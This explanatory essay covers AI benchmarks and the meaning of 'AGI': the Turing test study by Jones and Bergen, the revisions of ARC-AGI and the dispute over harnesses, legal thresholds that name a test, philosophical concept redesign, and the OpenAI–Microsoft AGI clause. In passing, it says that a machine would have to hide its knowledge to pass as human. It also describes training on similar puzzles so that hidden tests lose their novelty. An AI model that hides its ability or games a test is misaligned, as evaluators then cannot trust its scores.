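Turing's 1950 imitation game was a much broader test than a board game, because the interrogator could raise almost any subject. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine and tried to tell which was which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

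In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this three-way version with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 online workers recruited on Prolific. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained. The researchers tested two language models with and without instructions to play a rather introverted 19-year-old who liked the internet and used slang. They also included an older model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

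| System | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen as the human by online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with character | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, without | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, without | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen had registered in advance that a model would pass if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the person. Both models met this standard when they played the character, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person.

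A different pass mark would have changed some of these verdicts. Turing predicted that interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time, and people often treat this prediction as the standard, which means a machine passes if it fools the interrogator at least 30% of the time. Without the character, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 reached 36% and 38% across both groups, so they pass by Turing's figure but fail the stricter standard among the undergraduates.

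Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests "humanlikeness" and is not a direct test of intelligence. Their transcripts support this. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and made small talk in 61%. Ignorance was among the more reliable signs of a real person, so a machine that knew too much would have to hide its knowledge to pass, an ability Turing was not trying to measure.

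Critics raised this objection decades before a machine passed the test. Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that human judges were too easy to fool. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passed by looking up stored replies to every possible conversation. Others asked for a harder version of the test. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass by 2029, under rules that had judges interview each candidate for two hours. Anyone who applies those rules today is using a standard that was public 23 years before Jones and Bergen's result.

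### Three versions of the ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles are a useful case because their makers have published their reasons for each revision. François Chollet released the first version in 2019 to test his idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and very little knowledge. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests and an annual competition.

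| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | 20% | | |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing | | |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, as released | 53% | 3% | |
| 2025 | Competition winner | | 24% | |
| March 2026 | Best general model at launch | | | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | | 62.7% or 99.9% |
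| December 2026 | Competition winners | | 91.25% | 72.56% |

(The scores come from several hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.)

On 5 December 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) called version 1 of the ARC-AGI test, then five years old, "unbeaten". The best competition score that year was 55.5%, against a target of 85%. On 20 December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) called this a genuine breakthrough but said that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. The same post announced that a harder version of the test was coming.

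Work on version 2 had begun about three years earlier, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) attribute the decision to build it to problems that the first competition exposed. No single entry in 2020 solved more than 20% of the hidden puzzles, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by trying enormous numbers of short programs until one fitted. Nearly half the test therefore rewarded raw computing power. Competitors had also received some 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles over the years, which could have let them tune their programs to those puzzles.

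Version 2 of ARC-AGI kept the coloured grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, which makes blind search much less effective. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on 407 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. The same released version of o3 scored 53% on version 1 and 3% on version 2.

ARC Prize had started on a third version by December 2024, before version 2 was public. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best competition score on version 2 in 2025 was still only 24%. More reasons to replace version 2 emerged in the meantime. In ARC Prize's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct code numbers for the puzzle colours without being given them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this strongly suggests that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar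 puzzles and train it on the answers, so that the hidden test puzzles are no longer new to it.

Version 3 replaced the grids with 135 small video games that have no instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap for systems that beat the human figure. If a good human player finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The paper also says in advance what would count as beating the test: matching human efficiency, on average, in hidden games that the system has never seen.

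ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the opening scores as 100% for humans and 0.26% for "frontier AI", the most advanced models of the time. The human score meant that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game had completed it, so it described what people could do as a group, not how a typical person scored. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that, under the formula used for AI, the average tester would score about 48% on the public games, still far above the models' score.

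### Why Astra has two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with one *harness*, the software that passes information between the game and the model, and 99.9% on the same games with another.

In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises older material when the conversation gets too long. This difference matters a great deal in a game without instructions, because a player learns the rules by forming guesses and checking them over many moves.

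OpenAI had found the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time threw away the model's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the game history. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

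Astra's results show the same thing more clearly. Under the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper. Astra could already work out these games, but the standard harness hid much of that ability.

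ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Equal treatment is a good reason to keep publishing that score, but the argument about AGI is less convincing because the human testers kept their memories between moves. The adapter score is more relevant to a risk threshold, since people who use the model for real work can also keep its reasoning.

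In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the test's makers at ARC Prize accept that Astra cleared the bar they had set, and call this a major milestone. But they deny that it proves AGI, because the test's games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas much of what people do has no clear end point. They also point out that they said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

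ARC Prize's earlier publicity is harder to square with this modesty. In April, its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* said of the gap between people and machines: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." This treats a low score as proof that AGI has not arrived, even though a high score wouldn't prove that it has. The two positions are consistent if AGI means being able to learn *any* skill as efficiently as a person, because one clear failure would then rule it out and no single success could establish it. But unless the makers of such tests say when they would stop, they can keep using new ones to refute AGI indefinitely.

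Chollet wrote in 2024 that AGI will be here when creating tasks "easy for regular humans but hard for AI becomes simply impossible". That is a fair rule for when to stop making new tests, and the next version will show whether ARC Prize follows it. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, ARC-AGI-4 is planned for early 2027 and is about inventing new ideas. Most people seldom do that. If ordinary people can't solve the new tasks either, then by Chollet's rule a machine's failure on them won't show whether AGI has arrived.

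### Telling a correction from a moved goalpost

A test is a proxy for intelligence, and people should replace it if it fails as a proxy, but not merely because they dislike the result. To tell which is happening, it helps to ask whether they announced the change before the result, and whether their reason also applies to earlier cases, including ones where applying it would be inconvenient.

Announcing a new standard before a machine meets the old one is strong evidence of good faith, because nobody can tailor a standard to a result that doesn't exist yet. But this can't be a strict requirement. Before Deep Blue, nobody could be sure that a narrow program would beat the world champion, and it would be silly to forbid people from changing their standard once the match showed this. When people change a standard after the result, consistency matters more as evidence of good faith.

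| Change | Before the result? | Does the reason fit earlier cases? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter drops chess | No | Yes, narrow programs already did arithmetic well | Correction |
| Go no longer counts because it is a closed game | No | No, for anyone who accepted Go in 1997 | Moved goalpost for them |
| Turing's game tests humanlikeness | Yes, critics had doubted it since the 1960s | Yes, ELIZA fooled some people too | Correction |
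| ARC version 1 to version 2 | Yes | Yes, it discounts the 2020 entries as well | Correction |
| ARC version 2 to version 3 | Yes | Yes, training on similar puzzles also spoils version 1 | Correction |
| ARC version 3 to version 4 | Partly, as ARC Prize had promised new versions but not this subject | Depends on whether ordinary people can do the tasks | Undecided |

Go is the clearest case against the sceptics. In 1997 it was an attractive test because brute-force search could not solve it. AlphaGo then won by combining search with learned judgement, which is what people had asked for. Anyone who accepted Go on those terms but rejected it in 2016 because the board is a closed world had changed the standard, since the board was just as closed in 1997. This criticism applies to Baillie only if he had once accepted Go as a test.

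Musser writes that the field redrew the boundary between human and machine after chess, Go and chatbots, to keep the two apart. But a field is made up of many people, who can hold different standards. When Block rejected Turing's test 31 years after Turing proposed it, neither of them changed his standard. Accusing someone of moving the boundary is fair only if that person or institution accepted a test and later refused its result.

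Even if a test has to predate the result, people can still choose one that suits their view. The AGI Society lists well over a dozen proposed tests, from making coffee in a stranger's kitchen to holding down a job. A sceptic can always pick one that the latest model hasn't passed, an enthusiast can pick one that it has, and both can truthfully say that their test is years old. People therefore also have to commit to a test before the result, as Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage did when they fixed the pass mark for their ten tasks in advance.

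### When developers lower the bar

Musser observes that AI companies have lately been trying to erase the distinction that earlier researchers kept redrawing. They have commercial reasons to do so, because announcing AGI would help promote their products.

In the harness dispute, The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* accuses OpenAI of declaring the AGI era on the strength of the 99.9% score. The official rules did become more generous after OpenAI complained. In the spring, ARC Prize had ruled out harnesses for official scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its July results, Chollet told critics that harnesses designed for the test were still banned but general settings available to every customer were acceptable.

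That change meets the rule reasonably well. It came after GPT-5.6 Sol's result but before Astra's, and the reason for it applies to any company. Google's Gemini 4 Argon later rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with an adapter. ARC Prize also publishes and labels both scores, so readers can ignore the higher one. The Next Web is right that the harness produced the higher score, but wrong to imply that the score therefore isn't the model's, since the adapter supplied no solutions to the games.

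Going from Astra's score to the announcement of an "AGI era" is what lowered the standard for AGI. ARC Prize had said in advance that a perfect score would not show AGI, and neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang named another test that Astra had passed. OpenAI's charter already defines AGI. If Brockman thinks that definition is wrong, he could say why and what should replace it. Announcing an "AGI era" without mentioning the charter's demanding definition lets the company use an easier one in public without revising the charter.

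Setting a lower standard for intelligence is not always an evasion. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 declaration that AGI had arrived also came after the fact. But even readers who reject their definition can see that they apply it consistently, because they accept what it implies for weak models as well as strong ones.

### If a threshold names a test

Suppose a regulator in April 2026 had imposed extra duties on any model that scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3. That score would have seemed a long way off. In May, the best result in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* was 0.43%. By September, Astra met the threshold with the adapter but not without it. The regulator could not have predicted this from the slow progress on version 1, and would have had four months after the May result to prepare.

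The choice of harness would also determine which companies the duties applied to. In the December results that Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% under the standard harness, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under that harness and 100% with an adapter. A rule that said only "80% on ARC-AGI-3" would let OpenAI argue that its model was exempt, but one that specified the adapter would cover the model.

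Special preparation causes the opposite problem. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built for the competition from an open model. Using a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on the version 3 public leaderboard, higher than GPT-6 Astra's score under the standard harness. This doesn't mean the smaller system is more dangerous, but a 70% threshold could have imposed duties on it and not on Astra.

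A law could keep its test up to date by referring to "the current version of ARC-AGI", but each new version could then change which models the law covers. The arrival of version 2 would have cut o3's official score from 53% to 3% and ended any duty triggered by a score between those figures, with no change in what the model could do. Making the test harder is harmless in a debate about the nature of intelligence, but when a legal threshold depends on the test, a private organisation can cancel safeguards without meaning to. ARC Prize plans a new version roughly every year, for sound scientific reasons unrelated to legal duties. It may also publish a model's score as late as 30 days after public release, which is too late for a safeguard that must be in place before release.

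A threshold that names a test should therefore specify the version, the harness and the amount of preparation allowed. When a better test arrives, the regulator can apply it to new systems while keeping existing duties in force until there is evidence that a system is less dangerous than its score suggested. Some systems will deserve an exemption. Deep Blue, for example, passed what many people had considered a test of general intelligence, but was not dangerous. But the regulator should have to justify any exemption with a reason that would apply equally to the next company's model.

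## How philosophers judge and redesign a disputed concept

A word like "intelligence" is harder to replace than a test because people disagree about what the word is for. Philosophers have developed ways to tell whether such a disagreement can end, and ways to design a better concept if it can't. This design work now has its own branch of philosophy, *conceptual engineering*, whose practitioners assess and redesign concepts for a purpose instead of only analysing existing ones.

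### Contested or merely confused

Some arguments about a word stop once people notice they are using it for two different things. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that others never stop, even among reasonable people who understand one another. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

He explained the idea with an imaginary sport, something like skittles. Each team has its own style of bowling: one relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. There are no points and no judges. The champions are the team that plays best, and every team's supporters sincerely believe that theirs does. One team may have the largest and loudest following at the moment, but the other teams' supporters don't accept that this makes it the best, and they keep trying to win people over.

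Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. "Intelligence" meets most of them.

| Gallie's condition | In the game | "Intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| The word credits someone with an achievement | "Champions" is praise | Usually |
| The achievement has several parts | Speed, direction, spin | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Each team favours one | Yes, as with the weight given to memory |
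| Standards shift in ways nobody can predict | New conditions favour new styles | Yes, as chess showed |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Supporters argue with rivals | Sometimes |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | An admired team of the past | Doubtful |
| Competition plausibly improves the achievement | Rivalry improves the bowling | Plausible in research |

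*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a dog intelligent reports that it learns quickly and also thinks well of it. The paper traces disagreements over AGI to such evaluations. Leaving physical tasks out of a definition, for example, treats mental work as more important than manual work. But an official discussing risk may call a model intelligent without praising it, meaning only that it is dangerous.

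The condition about an original example matters most, because Gallie used it, together with the condition about competition, to separate contested concepts from confused ones. The human mind is the obvious example of intelligence, but Legg and Hutter's definition does not refer to people, and Alison Gopnik denies that even people have general intelligence. If the two sides share no example, they may be using one word for several concepts.

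*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, leaves open whether the dispute meets this condition. Because the dispute partly fits Gallie's account, the paper predicts that evidence about what systems can do won't end it by itself. The prediction is sensible, but the same would happen if people were simply confusing two meanings of "intelligence", and using a separate word for each would be a much easier fix.

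Gallie thought that people could argue rationally even in a dispute that never ends. In his example, a brilliant display of fast bowling can give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to switch, and firmer supporters can recognize its merit without switching. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency at the ARC games could likewise give someone who half believes that models learn quickly a good reason to accept that view. Gallie also warned that the rivalry may do more harm than good. Competition between definitions of intelligence has produced better tests for researchers, but another decade of it would do little to help a company that has to decide within days whether to lock down a model.

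### What the concept is for

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the classic method of redesign in 1950 and named it *explication*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The new concept has to meet four requirements:

- *Similarity.* People can use it in most of the places where they used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences.
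- *Exactness.* Explicit rules say how to use it.
- *Fruitfulness.* It helps people to state general laws or to connect one theory with another.
- *Simplicity.* It is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

The requirements can conflict, so meeting one better may mean meeting another less well. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales. Biologists adopted a concept that excluded them, giving up some similarity to the everyday concept because the new grouping was more useful for research, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains.

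Carnap was thinking of science, but a concept that satisfies a scientist can still be useless to a regulator. For example, Legg and Hutter's formula is exact and fairly simple, but nobody can calculate its result. Brun (2016) limits explication to theoretical purposes and separates it from redesigning concepts for other ends. In a risk threshold, "fruitful" therefore needs a practical meaning, such as whether using the concept places duties on the systems that pose the danger.

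In a 2000 paper on gender and race, Sally Haslanger began by asking what people want these concepts for and which definitions would serve that purpose. Her own purpose was to expose and fight injustice. She proposed, roughly, that a woman is someone whom others systematically subordinate because of bodily features that they take as signs of a female role in reproduction. Under this definition, a queen whom nobody subordinates would not count as a woman. Haslanger accepted such results, which would be a serious fault in a dictionary, because she wanted a concept that picks out an injustice.

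Critics can use the same method. Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that the definition leaves out some trans women, whom a feminist concept ought to include. She judged the definition by its purpose, which is more useful than objecting that it departs from ordinary speech.

Asking what a concept is for, as Haslanger does, often shows that "intelligence" is unnecessary. A school psychologist may want the word to find children who need extra help. But a regulator worried that an AI system will break into other companies' computers wants to know what it can break into, how long it can work without supervision and whether anyone could stop it. A rule based on those answers would not need the word "intelligent".

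### Banning the word

David Chalmers's 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes" describes a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. He begins with a puzzle from William James. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people agree on where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, they have nothing left to argue about.

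Chalmers tests a dispute by banning the disputed word and looking for a part of the original disagreement that both sides can still state. If there is one, the dispute is at least partly about the world; otherwise, it is usually just verbal.

Suppose Ana and Ben are arguing about a model that found a security flaw human experts had missed. Ana calls the model intelligent. Ben says it isn't, because it only recombines things it has read. They agree not to use the word "intelligent". They also ban "think", "understand" and "really", because using those words would restart the same argument.

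Ben might now predict that the model will fail on software unlike anything in its training data, while Ana expects it to succeed. This is a real disagreement, and they can settle much of it by writing such software and testing the model on it.

Or Ben might expect the model to succeed there too, and say only that it gets its results by a different process from a person's. Ana can then ask what difference the process makes. If Ben thinks it will cause the model to fail in some rare situation, they can test that. If he expects the same behaviour in every situation, the rest of the argument has no practical importance for anyone worried about break-ins.

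Ben could also mean that the model has no conscious experience. The method may not work here. Chalmers allows that some concepts are so basic that nobody can restate a dispute about them in other words, and he suggests conscious experience and the moral "ought" as candidates. In those cases, failing to restate the dispute doesn't show that it was only about words.

The same ban removes most of the September argument over Astra. Without the word "AGI", Greg Brockman and Gary Marcus could probably agree on nearly every published score. They would still have worthwhile disagreements about what the next models will be able to do and how much anyone should trust OpenAI's announcements.

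### Turing's replacement question

Alan Turing redesigned a concept in this way in 1950. He refused to answer the question "Can machines think?" by studying how people normally use the words, since that would make it a matter for an opinion poll. He instead asked whether a machine could do well in the imitation game, a question he described as "expressed in relatively unambiguous words".

Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads the game as a thought experiment. Many readers have instead taken it as an *operational definition*, one that equates a concept with a procedure for measuring it, but Miłkowski points out that Turing explicitly declined to define thinking. At the time, Ludwig Wittgenstein held that saying "a machine thinks" was somehow nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. On Miłkowski's reading, anyone who can imagine a machine keeping up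 an open-ended conversation has already accepted that the idea of a thinking machine makes sense, even if nobody ever builds one.

Miłkowski supports this by comparing Turing's 1950 paper with his earlier one on computable numbers. The earlier paper gave the informal idea of calculation an exact mathematical definition, which is explication in Carnap's sense. In 1950 Turing had no comparable theory of intelligence, so he offered a scenario that might encourage people to look for one.

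Miłkowski also reports some evidence on the other side. He used language software to analyze about 185,000 words of Turing's writing and found that "test" and "example" were the terms Turing used most like "definition". This gives some support to readers who took the test for a definition. However, the collection is small for this kind of analysis, and the close reading of what Turing said he was doing seems the better guide.

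The episode also shows what can go wrong when people use a redesigned concept for another purpose. Turing's game was good at helping people imagine machine intelligence, but much worse as a pass-fail test, because Turing gave no detailed scoring rules and Jones and Bergen's results changed with the standard they applied.

Turing also thought that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. A person who has worked out the rules behind its behaviour will see less intelligence in it. This plausibly explains the AI effect, but it would be a poor basis for a threshold. A regulator's staff would find a model less intelligent as they learned how it worked, and the duties would lapse even though the model was as dangerous as before.

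### Three objections to redesign

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He wrote that a scientific replacement doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday concept, any more than a physiology textbook helps a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Turing had anticipated this objection when he admitted that he couldn't drop the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether his substitute was appropriate.

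Carnap answered Strawson by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but worse than a specialized tool for some of them. Herman Cappelen gave another reply in his 2018 book *Fixing Language*, arguing that topics are broader than definitions, so people can change a definition and stay on the topic. For example, legislators who extended marriage to same-sex couples were still legislating about marriage.

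When people revise a risk threshold, the subject they need to preserve is the harm. A rule can drop the word "superintelligence" without changing the subject, provided it still covers the dangerous systems. Keeping the word but defining it by something unrelated to the danger does change the subject.

Similarity to the old meaning still matters if the old word stays in use, because the public will go on reading the word in the old way. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the resulting opportunity "conceptual arbitrage". A developer can meet a modest technical definition of a grand word, and outsiders will assume that it has achieved what the word ordinarily means.

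Cappelen also raised the best-known practical objection, though he thinks people should keep trying to redesign concepts despite it. He argues that the meaning of a word depends on its history, on experts, on how a whole community uses it and on what the world is like. Nobody controls these things, and people rarely know enough about them to predict what an attempted change will do.

This objection is strong against any plan to fix what the public means by AGI, but much weaker against a definition clause. For instance, California's wildlife code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, and in 2022 a state appeal court held that officials could therefore protect bumblebees under the endangered species law. The definition doesn't require Californians to call a bee a fish in everyday speech. The drafters still didn't fully control how the clause was read, since a lower court had taken it to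 cover only invertebrates that live in water.

AI companies may have the opposite problem of finding redesign too easy. Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of a few fringe movements. A company that writes the definition, runs the tests and announces the result comes close to awarding itself the championship, which no team could do in Gallie's sport.

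A definition isn't wrong just because its author has an interest in the outcome, though. Looking for a disinterested author may be hopeless, since academics have reputations and research programmes to protect and sceptics have books to sell. It's more practical to ask who decides that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can appeal that decision and who may change the definition later.

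### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones built these questions into a framework for judging definitions of AGI. It has five criteria, each scored low, partial or high:

- *Test.* Could competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
- *Breadth.* Does the definition require ability across very different fields, fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for?
- *Autonomy.* Does it say whether a system has to act on its own, or whether performing when prompted is enough?
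- *Comparison.* Does it say exactly whom or what the system has to match?
- *Stability.* Does the same rule keep a comparable meaning over time?

The framework gives no total score because a single number would hide the differences it is meant to show. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies a pass, what outside checks exist and who can revise the rule. Because the audit is separate, a high technical score cannot make up for a company certifying itself.

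Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the strong claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from sources published in 2024 and 2025.

| Basis of the definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does it certify the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
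| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Levels (DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

AGI could be said to have arrived only under the performance-based definition, which had the weakest scores. The claim sounds stronger than it is because its reference to a well-educated adult suggests the full range of that adult's abilities, but it covers only the tasks the systems do well.

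The result deserves some caution. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same scores. The performance-based definition is also a composite of common phrases, written for the exercise, whereas the other rows contain definitions that somebody had proposed. The composite was bound to score badly on breadth and comparison because it names no tasks and no comparison group.

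Some of the evidence is also outdated. The verdict on learning efficiency relied on the 2025 competition scores on version 2 of the ARC puzzles, which the 2026 winners far surpassed. There will still be support for Majumdar's point that a verdict on AGI depends on choices the speaker has to state.

The audit is also useful to countries that build no leading models and take their definitions from abroad. Aguilera Briones argues that these countries need enough expertise to challenge an imported definition and to refuse a revision, which costs far less than building their own models. Giving control of the definition to a domestic ministry or a favoured national company would not be enough, because either could distort it just as a foreign laboratory could.

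### A contract and an alarm

Aguilera Briones designed the paper's criteria for *adjudication*, which means settling in public whether a system is AGI. A definition used in a risk threshold to trigger protection early can reasonably produce false alarms that would be unacceptable in adjudication. A definition that works well for settling a contract could therefore still fail to protect people.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two jobs can be. Let p be the probability that a system has crossed the line, F the cost of acting when it hasn't, and M the cost of failing to act when it has. Acting is worthwhile when

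p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose two companies have agreed to transfer valuable rights once AGI exists. A wrong "yes" hurts one of them about as much as a wrong "no" hurts the other, so F equals M and the rights should move only if p is above 50%. Now suppose a false alarm means an unnecessary month of extra security, while a miss does 49 times as much damage. The extra security should begin once p is above 2%. If the evidence puts p at 10%, the security should begin because p is five times the threshold, but the rights should not move because p is still far below 50%.

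The two jobs also need different timing. An expert panel that takes six months to reach a verdict both companies will accept may work well for the contract, but by then a dangerous model could have been in public use for five months. Conversely, no reasonable company would give up its contractual rights on a 2% suspicion.

An alarm can still be exact, even when what it indicates about real attacks is uncertain. For example, a developer can tell whether a model has broken into a practice network in at least one of 20 attempts. So the criteria for a clear test and a stable rule apply fairly well to early protection, but the demand for near-certainty about the larger concept doesn't.

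### Dropping the term

Chalmers bans a word only for the length of one argument, but some critics would retire "AGI" permanently, or at least stop aiming for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that it is a bad guiding goal for AI research. They say the shared term makes people think they agree when they don't, and its vagueness makes scientific claims about it hard to refute. Using it also makes choices about values look technical and allows money or luck to determine the goal. Calling a tool "general" lets developers put off deciding what it is for, and the people whom the technology will affect have little say. The paper recommends many specific goals, chosen with much wider participation.

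Hanna and Bender go further and treat AGI as a vague promise that helps technology companies to raise money and avoid accountability. They link it to a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. Their description of chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words, now looks weaker, because models built on that technique have since helped to solve famous mathematical problems. But their complaint about the term doesn't depend on the systems being weak, since a vague word can also help to sell a powerful product.

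*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* presents the opposing view that researchers should keep the goal and improve the definition. DeepMind's levels of AGI, for example, separate several disagreements that the term alone combines. The paper concedes that such efforts might work, but argues that people usually want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. It also argues that "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

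A better reply for risk thresholds is that a list of specific dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers somebody thought of, and a system that can do many things is more likely to be dangerous in a way that isn't on the list. That is a good reason to measure breadth, but not much of a reason to call the result AGI, since "does professional-level work in 30 unrelated fields" expresses the same worry and is easier to check.

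The advice to be specific suits a threshold well, but the advice to pursue many goals at once suits it less, because a developer needs to know whether the duty applies to its current model. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues allow that strong consensus may become crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. Shared safeguards against dangerous AI are a similar case. Even if every researcher gave up the term, it would remain in existing contracts and statutes, and a court or panel would still have to decide what it meant there.

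## Contracts and laws that turn on AGI or superintelligence

From 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether AGI existed. It is the best-documented case of people having to act on a definition of AGI, and the companies rewrote its terms repeatedly before abandoning the term. Legislators, campaigners and diplomats have also begun to use "AGI" and "superintelligence" in public texts, though less usually depends on how the terms are defined.

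### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would pay for computing power by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Their contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

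OpenAI said in 2023 that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology, so it would have no right to an AGI system. Press accounts often say instead that Microsoft would lose all access to OpenAI's technology.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a "yes" and Microsoft from a "no", and OpenAI's own board would decide. The clause was meant to stop a world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company, and a nonprofit board was a reasonable choice for that purpose, despite what looks like an obvious conflict of interest. But the board had no agreed test to apply, so if it had said yes, Microsoft could have pointed to all the valuable work that people still did better than AI.

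In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the companies added a definition of "Sufficient AGI" to their contract. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, says that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share of those profits was then $92 billion. The board could decide this before OpenAI earned the money, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding.

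This gave Microsoft some control over the verdict. It also tied the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights to the point at which its investment could pay off in full. That condition makes sense for an investor but has little to do with general intelligence. A company can make profits of about $100 billion without it, as Apple has done in a single year, mostly by selling phones.

People soon described the profit test in ways that would give different results. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says that the systems "need to generate" returns of about $100 billion, and that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that the systems need only "have the ability to generate" such profits. Others wrote of $100 billion in revenue, which a company can take in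 while losing money.

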